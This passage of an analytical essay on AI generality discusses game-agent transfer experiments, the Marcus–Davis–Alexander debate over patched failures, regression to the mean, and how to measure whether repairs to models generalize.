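To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on one game, froze it, and moved it to the other. It could no longer adjust its weights, but it could still write a new rulebook. These are the results on Minesweeper:

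| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the rules | 25.8% |
| CEL, trained on Frozen Lake | 46.9% |
| CEL, trained on Minesweeper | 53.5% |
| CEL, trained on Minesweeper, with new layouts | 50.4% |

An agent trained only on Frozen Lake did nearly as well at Minesweeper as one trained on Minesweeper. The researchers report that the agent trained on Minesweeper also improved as it played Frozen Lake. They conclude that CEL agents transfer their ability to learn by reasoning and planning. People are supposed to carry the same ability from chess to Go.

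Each figure comes from 256 games, so a gain of 21 points is unlikely to be luck. But the comparison can't show whether the training on Frozen Lake caused it. The transferred agent also rewrote its rulebook every five games, while the untrained model knew the rules but had no chance to write a rulebook from experience. A fairer comparison would let an untrained model write a rulebook in the same way. If that model also won about 47% of its games, the training on Frozen Lake would have contributed nothing.

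The two games are also more alike than they sound. Both use small text grids in which a few squares end the game. The training might have taught the model to read such grids carefully and check each square before choosing it, which would help in both games and perhaps in few others. A language model has also almost certainly read the rules of Minesweeper, so it may have recognised the game instead of working out the rules itself.

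The rulebook makes CEL unusually easy to examine. Its Minesweeper rules are mostly right, but they include the false claim that a won board has no unrevealed cells left. The mines stay covered, and another line gives the correct condition. A person who plays well can hold a muddled rule too, so the mistake isn't strong evidence against CEL. It does show that one can learn much more from an agent's stated theory than from its win rate.

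### Larger training studies

Several studies in 2026 trained agents on far more material. Luo and colleagues report these results:

| System | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | About 2,400 hours of play from public collections and Honkai: Star Rail, then further training in that game | Two side quests in Honkai: Star Rail that it had not trained on | Milestones reached rose from 34% and 48% to 80% and 84% with reinforcement learning |
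| Player-1 | 6,044 recorded playthroughs, then 16 artificial environments | MineDojo-300, a set of Minecraft tasks | 38.3% success, against 12.6% for the best rival |
| Game2Player | 307 hours of play in 568 environments adapted from web games | GameWorld, an independent benchmark | Progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1% |

Gamer's result is the least relevant, because a new quest in a familiar game keeps the same controls and most of the same rules. Player-1's result is hard to interpret without knowing how much its training resembled Minecraft. Game2Player offers the best evidence for transfer, because the researchers used a test made by others to compare the same model before and after training, and found a large gain.

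Even so, Luo and colleagues warn that success in an unseen game may come from shared skills, such as finding one's way and using objects, rather than from reasoning about unfamiliar rules. Similarly, the study of 120 training configurations found that skill at the controls carried over most widely. This is real transfer, since people who have played many video games also benefit from knowing how a controller works, but it would not prepare an agent for a game with strange rules.

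AI GameStore already has the material for a cleaner experiment on transfer. Two students played 30 of its games and invented a new version of each, but the researchers have not yet tested models on these versions. In one original game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the new version, the cat chases the mouse anywhere, but only when it can see the mouse. Half the people and half the models could practise the original before trying the new version, while the rest spent the same time on an unrelated game. The difference in how well the two halves play the new version would measure transfer directly, and would show whether people gain more from practising the original than models do.

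## What a failed transfer proves, and whether patches add up

Suppose someone ran that experiment, and a model gained nothing from practising the original game. Whether this would show a lack of general intelligence depends on whether we define general intelligence as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree.

On the strict reading, a system has general intelligence only if it can match people on every game that people can learn, so one failure on a fair test shows that it lacks general intelligence. No single person meets that standard. Only two of the 14 people who tried BP35 finished it, and it would be surprising if either could learn every other game that somebody can win. A more sensible standard would include only games that most people can learn, but someone would have to decide how many people count as "most" and how long they may practise. Failing a game that only just meets those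 criteria would be weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the other reading in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Under their definition, which is close to Legg and Hutter's, a system's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of environment it can do this in. Even very simple systems succeed in some environments and no system succeeds in all of them, so general intelligence has to be a matter of degree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make.

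Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier that mislabels a photograph after changes too small for anyone to see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't detect. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

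They conclude that sceptics can't justifiably use a bizarre failure on one task as evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that enthusiasts can't use one success, such as a high IQ score, as evidence of humanlike abilities in general. Neither result is proof, but it is slightly too strong to say that neither is evidence. A single failure can make it more likely that a system is narrow, by an amount that depends on the test.

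### How much one failure should count

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system is equally likely to be narrow or general before it is tested. Suppose also that narrow systems fail a fair test on an unfamiliar game 90% of the time, and general ones fail it 10% of the time. If 100 systems of each kind take the test, 90 narrow ones and 10 general ones fail, so a system that fails is 90% likely to be narrow.

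Now suppose the setup is poor, perhaps because it discards most of what the player has learned, so a general system fails 70% of the time. Then 90 narrow systems and 70 general ones fail. The chance that a failed system is narrow is 90/160, or about 56%, barely more than before the test.

| Test | Chance that the system is narrow after a failure | Chance that it is general after a success |
|---|---|---|
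| Fair | 90% | 90% |
| Poor setup | 56% | 75% |

A success in the poor setup is still fairly informative, because a handicap can explain a failure but not a success. Preparation, however, can help a narrow system win. If training on similar games let narrow systems win 60% of the time in the otherwise fair test, a success would make it only 60% likely that the system was general.

Repeating the test helps only if the failures have separate causes. Two independent failures in the fair test make it about 99% likely that the system is narrow. But if a harness loses the player's history in every game, that one defect may cause thirty failures. Changing the setup would then be more useful than adding games.

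How the tester found the failure also matters. Suppose a general system gets 1% of questions wrong and a narrow one gets 30% wrong. A tester tries 300 questions on one of these systems and publishes one mistake. The narrow system would almost certainly make at least one mistake, but the general system would too about 95% of the time. If we initially thought the system was equally likely to be either, learning that a mistake exists would raise the chance that it is narrow only from 50% to 51%. The total number of mistakes would nearly settle the question, because we would expect about three from the general system and ninety from the narrow one.

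### Marcus, Davis and Alexander

Developers often fix a failure soon after someone publishes it. The fullest debate about what this means was over common-sense questions rather than games. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued against the blogger Scott Alexander.

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. For example, it gave five as the total of two trophies plus another. That August he and Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one of their stories, someone drank cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead.

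Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, put both sets of questions to a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 questions right, depending on how strict the marking was, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the other set. He saw a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, a critic finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critic finds harder ones.

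Alexander doesn't claim that this proves Marcus wrong. He admits that someone could fix the silliest mistakes of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and still have nothing like human intelligence. But he argues that if people have some quality that these models lack, the published failures don't reveal it, since the next model usually corrects them.

This argument is stronger than a defence of patches, because its claim is that the failures disappeared without anyone trying to fix them. Alexander worried that OpenAI might have added Marcus's examples by hand, so he also tried a similar question for each of the GPT-2 examples, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added them.

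Others were more suspicious. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quoted OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors had labelled training data, and took it to mean that people were correcting the model's answers by hand. A LessWrong post, *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, alleged that a correction to one answer didn't carry over to variations of the question. However, OpenAI's statement describes a general method of training a model on labelled examples, and doesn't show that anyone entered answers to critics' questions.

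Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that the specific examples had changed but the kinds of error had not. He listed errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, failures to keep track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He thought the newer models had simply learned from more text, and he saw "zero qualitative change".

Davis gave the example of a popular trick, adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, which had greatly improved GPT-3's scores on some well-known tests. The trick failed the first time he tried it. He asked when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, with the explanation that a new cow takes nine months to be born.

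Marcus and Davis later explained in Communications of the ACM why they distrust success on published problems. Such problems often end up in the training data, and a small change in wording can make the model fail again. One example they discuss is the claim that GPT-3 had learned to reason about other people's beliefs. In the classic test, a character puts a toy somewhere and leaves, somebody moves it, and the model must predict where the character will look. Scientific articles had cited the two original papers on the test more than 11,000 times, so GPT-3's training data almost certainly included discussions of it. When the moved object was a bookmark, ChatGPT failed to predict that its owner would expect to find it where she had left it.

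### Rerunning all the questions

Davis also noticed a flaw in Alexander's method. He had retested only questions that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore ran their whole collection on the newer version:

| Year | Tests | Right | Wrong | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
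| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The six selected questions suggested that GPT-3 had improved dramatically, but its score on the full set rose by only five points. Some of its answers got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

This is good evidence that Alexander's count exaggerated the improvement, but weaker evidence that there was hardly any. With 80 questions, a five-point difference could easily be chance, and chance could also have hidden a considerably larger improvement. Davis and Marcus, who marked the answers themselves, agree that the newer version gave far fewer ridiculous ones, which a tally of right and wrong doesn't capture. The answers also varied between runs. Alexander got a clearly correct answer to the grape juice question, while Davis and Marcus got one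 they marked as flawed.

Later retests made the same argument with the same main weakness. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed, but this again doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on questions GPT-3 had got right. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, listed all 50 US states where GPT-4o had missed several. o1 also counted the vowels in the states' names, a variation on a question Marcus had asked about Canadian provinces.

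That post attributes the improvement partly to reasoning models' ability to check their own work. If so, method matters as well as size, and Alexander's prediction that larger models would be enough was only partly right. But Marcus's claim that the underlying problem had not changed also looks wrong now. GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of hidden games and write programs that predicted how objects would move, which is hard to describe as just richer imitation of text.

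### Why patches might not count

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have objected to measuring progress by failures removed. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticised the optimism of AI researchers in the 1960s. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a path to the goal. Dreyfus says that climbing a hill is no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going. On this view, the climber does gain height, but can't call it progress towards the sky without a reason to think the hill leads there.

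This is a sound objection to treating each repair as a step closer to general intelligence, but the comparison doesn't show that repairs will never get there. Alexander makes a similar point about Marcus's argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and reasoned badly. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many and reasoned somewhat better. The human brain may have the equivalent of 100 trillion, on an estimate he calls irresponsible. He finds it odd to conclude from this progression that no such system could ever match the brain, though he is close to 50–50 on whether people have some special machinery for modelling the world.

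Chollet raises a different objection, that experimenters can increase a system's skill with training data or built-in knowledge, and his definition of intelligence discounts both. He argues that skill at one task never demonstrates intelligence unless that task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

A patch usually requires somebody to notice that the system is failing, find out why, and fix it. A generally intelligent player would do much of this alone. In Chollet's terms, a long list of successful patches may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence more than the system's. He also mentions the machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, where winning programs are often too specialised to use on the practical problem behind the contest.

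Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure if people want a system to do only one specified task. Someone who just wants a reliable Go program can count every repair to KataGo as progress, because they don't care who found the fault.

### Why they might

The economist Robin Hanson sees general ability in nearly the opposite way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools lies in the more specific ones, and he sees no reason for mental tools to be different. He also says most innovation consists of small improvements. He recalls a record of the best locomotives from about 1800 onwards, in which even the biggest jumps were only a small part of the total improvement.

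If Hanson is right, a general mind is a very large stock of particular skills, and adding more skills is the way to build one. It then makes little sense to complain that patches leave out the essential ingredient, because no such ingredient exists.

People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. In answer to the objection that this seems to point to a single general ability, Hanson has argued that the pattern would appear even without one, as long as each task draws on many skills. To use invented numbers again, suppose there are 100 skills, and being good at one doesn't make a person any more or less likely to be good at another. Each task depends equally on 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 skills, and people's results on them will have a correlation of about 0.5.

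This also explains why some patches are more valuable than others. Improving a skill that half of all tasks use would help with all of those tasks, while telling Gemini to speak to a character twice to get the Lift Key helps with one moment in one game.

Hanson was pessimistic about how quickly patches would add up. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because it would need so many skills. He recalled that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could solve chess to be able to do anything, because they hadn't appreciated how varied other tasks are. He said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 might be one such example, though many small improvements could have caused it.

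The LessWrong discussion *Is General Intelligence Simple* raises the harder problem of how a mind that is only a collection of skills could learn a new one. Such a mind should do badly at anything too far from the skills it already has. The discussion suggests, as a partial answer, that new skills may be very hard to acquire the first time but then spread easily through language. People took hundreds of years to develop mathematics, but a student can learn a great deal of it in under four years of college.

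Alexander's account of the brain suggests that particular skills grow out of something more general. When one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over its work. People also have a fairly consistent brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. He infers that much of the brain starts out poorly differentiated and specialises as it learns.

Hanson and Chollet could both be right, because a general learning process could build up a large stock of particular skills. Hanson would then be describing the finished mind, and Chollet the process that produced it. Whether a new skill counts as progress towards general intelligence would then depend on where it came from. By that standard, the route-finding program that Astra wrote for itself counts for more than the helper that Joel Zhang gave Gemini.

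### Moving the goalposts

Alexander's cycle is a version of Pamela McCorduck's old complaint about AI's critics. Chollet quotes a similar remark by Reed that once people know how a machine does something "intelligent", they stop regarding it as intelligent. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who are not defending any particular system, list the shifting standard among the problems with "human-level intelligence".

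Marcus denies that he has moved the goalposts. He says they are in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he and Davis wrote before they had heard of GPT-2. He offered to bet that within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to win.

So the two sides agreed that the failures would continue but disagreed about what they meant. Few people could be questioned for a day without being caught out, so that is a strange standard to set. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is hardly a study, but a critic who thinks GPT-3's errors show that it has no model of the world needs to explain why the child's errors don't show the same about the child.

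Whether a critic has moved the goalposts depends on what the critic originally claimed. Someone who says "it can't do this, so it isn't generally intelligent" has named one requirement, and can name another without contradiction after a system meets the first, just as a person who passes the written exam still has to take the driving test. Someone who says "only a generally intelligent system could do this" has made a stronger claim, and owes a concession once a machine does it.

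People did make the stronger claim about chess. According to Alexander, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer writing poetry. Deep Blue showed that he had misjudged what chess requires. After that, people could reasonably stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, but only if they admitted that their old test had been wrong.

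A new goalpost can also correct a badly designed test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach may be so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that its benchmarks measure a talent for those puzzles. Critics who raised that objection when models scored below 1% can fairly repeat it now that models score near 100%, but those who thought of it only after scores rose deserve less trust.

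### Comparing patched and fresh failures

Much of this argument turns on something measurable, which is whether a repair helps only with the failures that prompted it. One could test it as follows:

1. Collect many failures of the same kind, such as games in which the player misunderstands what a key does.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, and show the developers only one.
3. Let the developers repair the system.
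4. Measure the improvement on each group, and divide the gain on the hidden failures by the gain on the ones that the developers saw.

Suppose success rises by 75 percentage points on the patched failures. If it rises by 5 points on the fresh ones, the ratio is 5/75, or about 0.07, and the developers have done little more than supply answers. If it rises by 60 points, the ratio is 0.8, and the system has learned something about that kind of problem.

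A high ratio doesn't show that a system is general, because the fresh failures are still of the same kind as the originals. To show generality, one would have to repeat the comparison with failures less and less like the originals. The ratio also depends on what counts as the same kind. The Duke harness improved the score on TR87 but not on BP35, so its ratio would depend heavily on which of these games one put in the hidden group.

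#### Why failures improve on their own

When testers retest a model only on the questions it failed, its score on them tends to rise even if nobody has changed the model. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will get about 50 wrong. If testers ask those 50 again, it will get about 25 right, so its score on them rises from 0% to about 50%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The model failed some of the selected questions by chance, and it will probably get some of those right the next time. The effect is usually smaller than in this example because there are some questions the model always gets wrong.

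The remedy is to rerun the unrepaired system on the same failures and subtract whatever it gains. If the unrepaired system also gains 5 points in each group, the corrected gains in the example with the ratio of 0.07 are 70 points on the patched failures and zero on the fresh ones. In the other example, the corrected gains are 70 and 55 points, and the ratio hardly changes.

Another solution is to select cases using one set of attempts and measure them using a new set. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure* (2026) does this with results from SkillsBench, a test of whether added instructions, called skills, help AI agents. From 1,202 comparisons with and without a skill, it selected those in which the skill seemed to do harm. The average loss was 56.2 percentage points on the attempts used for selection, but 9.9 on attempts kept separate. Over four-fifths of the apparent harm was therefore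 an effect of selection. The rest was probably real, since its 95% interval ran from 2.7 to 16.8 points.

*Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims that models have improved themselves, shows that the effect depends on which problems one selects. It used eight attempts at each of 10,999 mathematics problems to find 1,163 that a model solved about half the time, then retested each of those with 128 attempts. The average solve rate moved only from 52.2% to 55.2%, because results near the middle are about as likely to reflect good luck as bad. The paper also generalizes Davis's point about one-sided tests by noting that damage can show up only on problems a model could already solve, and new abilities only on problems it couldn't.

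A complete comparison would therefore include a third group of problems, those the system solved before the repair. Davis and Marcus complained in 2022 that nobody was measuring whether new versions lost old abilities. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) sets out to measure this for commercial models, question by question. It uses 900 questions from three benchmarks that were chosen because many of their questions get a mix of right and wrong answers when models try them ten times. A question that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, can't show any change when a new model replaces an old one.

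#### Results with language models

*RESCUE* (2026) repairs a model by retraining only a small set of its weights, chosen for their connection with particular errors. It tested the method on questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the failures chosen for repair | 0% → 53.5% | 6.0% → 75.5% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 80% → 91% | 73% → 77% |

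The two models look quite different when their gains are measured against how many questions each was getting wrong. Qwen's error rate on GSM8K fell from 20% to 9%, a reduction of about 55%, which is roughly as large as its improvement on the repaired failures. Llama's fell from 27% to 23%, a reduction of about 15%, although it had improved by 69.5 points on the repaired failures. The ratio of the GSM8K reduction to the improvement on repaired failures is therefore about 1 for Qwen and 0.2 for Llama. These estimates are rough, and they are too high if the GSM8K scores include questions that the developers repaired. Still, they suggest that the same method can produce a broad improvement in one model and a mostly local one in another.

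Llama did not improve on other kinds of problems. Its score on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, went from 48% to 47%, and its average on eight other benchmarks fell by about a point. A standard method of light retraining, used for comparison, harmed Llama far more, cutting its GSM8K score from 73% to 50%.

*Harness-R1* (2026) studies repairs to the harness instead of the model. It trains a language model to read ten failures by another model and then write one patch for each benchmark. The patches raised success by 8.9 points on 1,270 other tasks, including online shopping, household tasks described in text, and database queries. Two much larger models without this training wrote patches under the same conditions, and their patches lowered success by 4.3 and 0.4 points.

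These tasks were not selected for having failed, so regression to the mean can't explain the gain, and the gain is net of any harm to tasks that already worked. The patches together therefore helped on tasks beyond the ten examples. But each patch was tested on the benchmark it came from, so the result shows generalisation to new tasks of a familiar kind, much like a Go repair that works against new versions of the same attack.

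A patched system can also memorise and generalise at the same time. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) tested a small model after training to repair its tool use. On prompts from that training, the model mostly recited what it had memorised. But on 166 new items it beat an even smaller model, passing 27 that the other failed and failing nine that the other passed. Because the models differed in size, the repair may not explain the whole difference. Even so, we can't tell how a system will do on new problems just from finding that it has memorised its repairs.

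Patching is harder to check for across the whole industry because companies rarely publish their training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on the benchmarks that leading companies report with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. If companies were training specifically for the benchmarks they report, their models should look stronger on those. The study found no statistically significant sign of this. That counts against the most cynical view of benchmark progress, but companies might also prepare for benchmarks they don't report, which would hide the difference.

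Of the repairs to game-playing systems, OpenAI's two settings come closest to a high ratio, because they were tried on public games and the same kind of support then helped a newer model on hidden games. KataGo's repairs look much worse because they stopped the old ring attacks but not a new one. That new attack came from an attacker trained to win, though, and a random selection of new ring positions would probably give a higher ratio.
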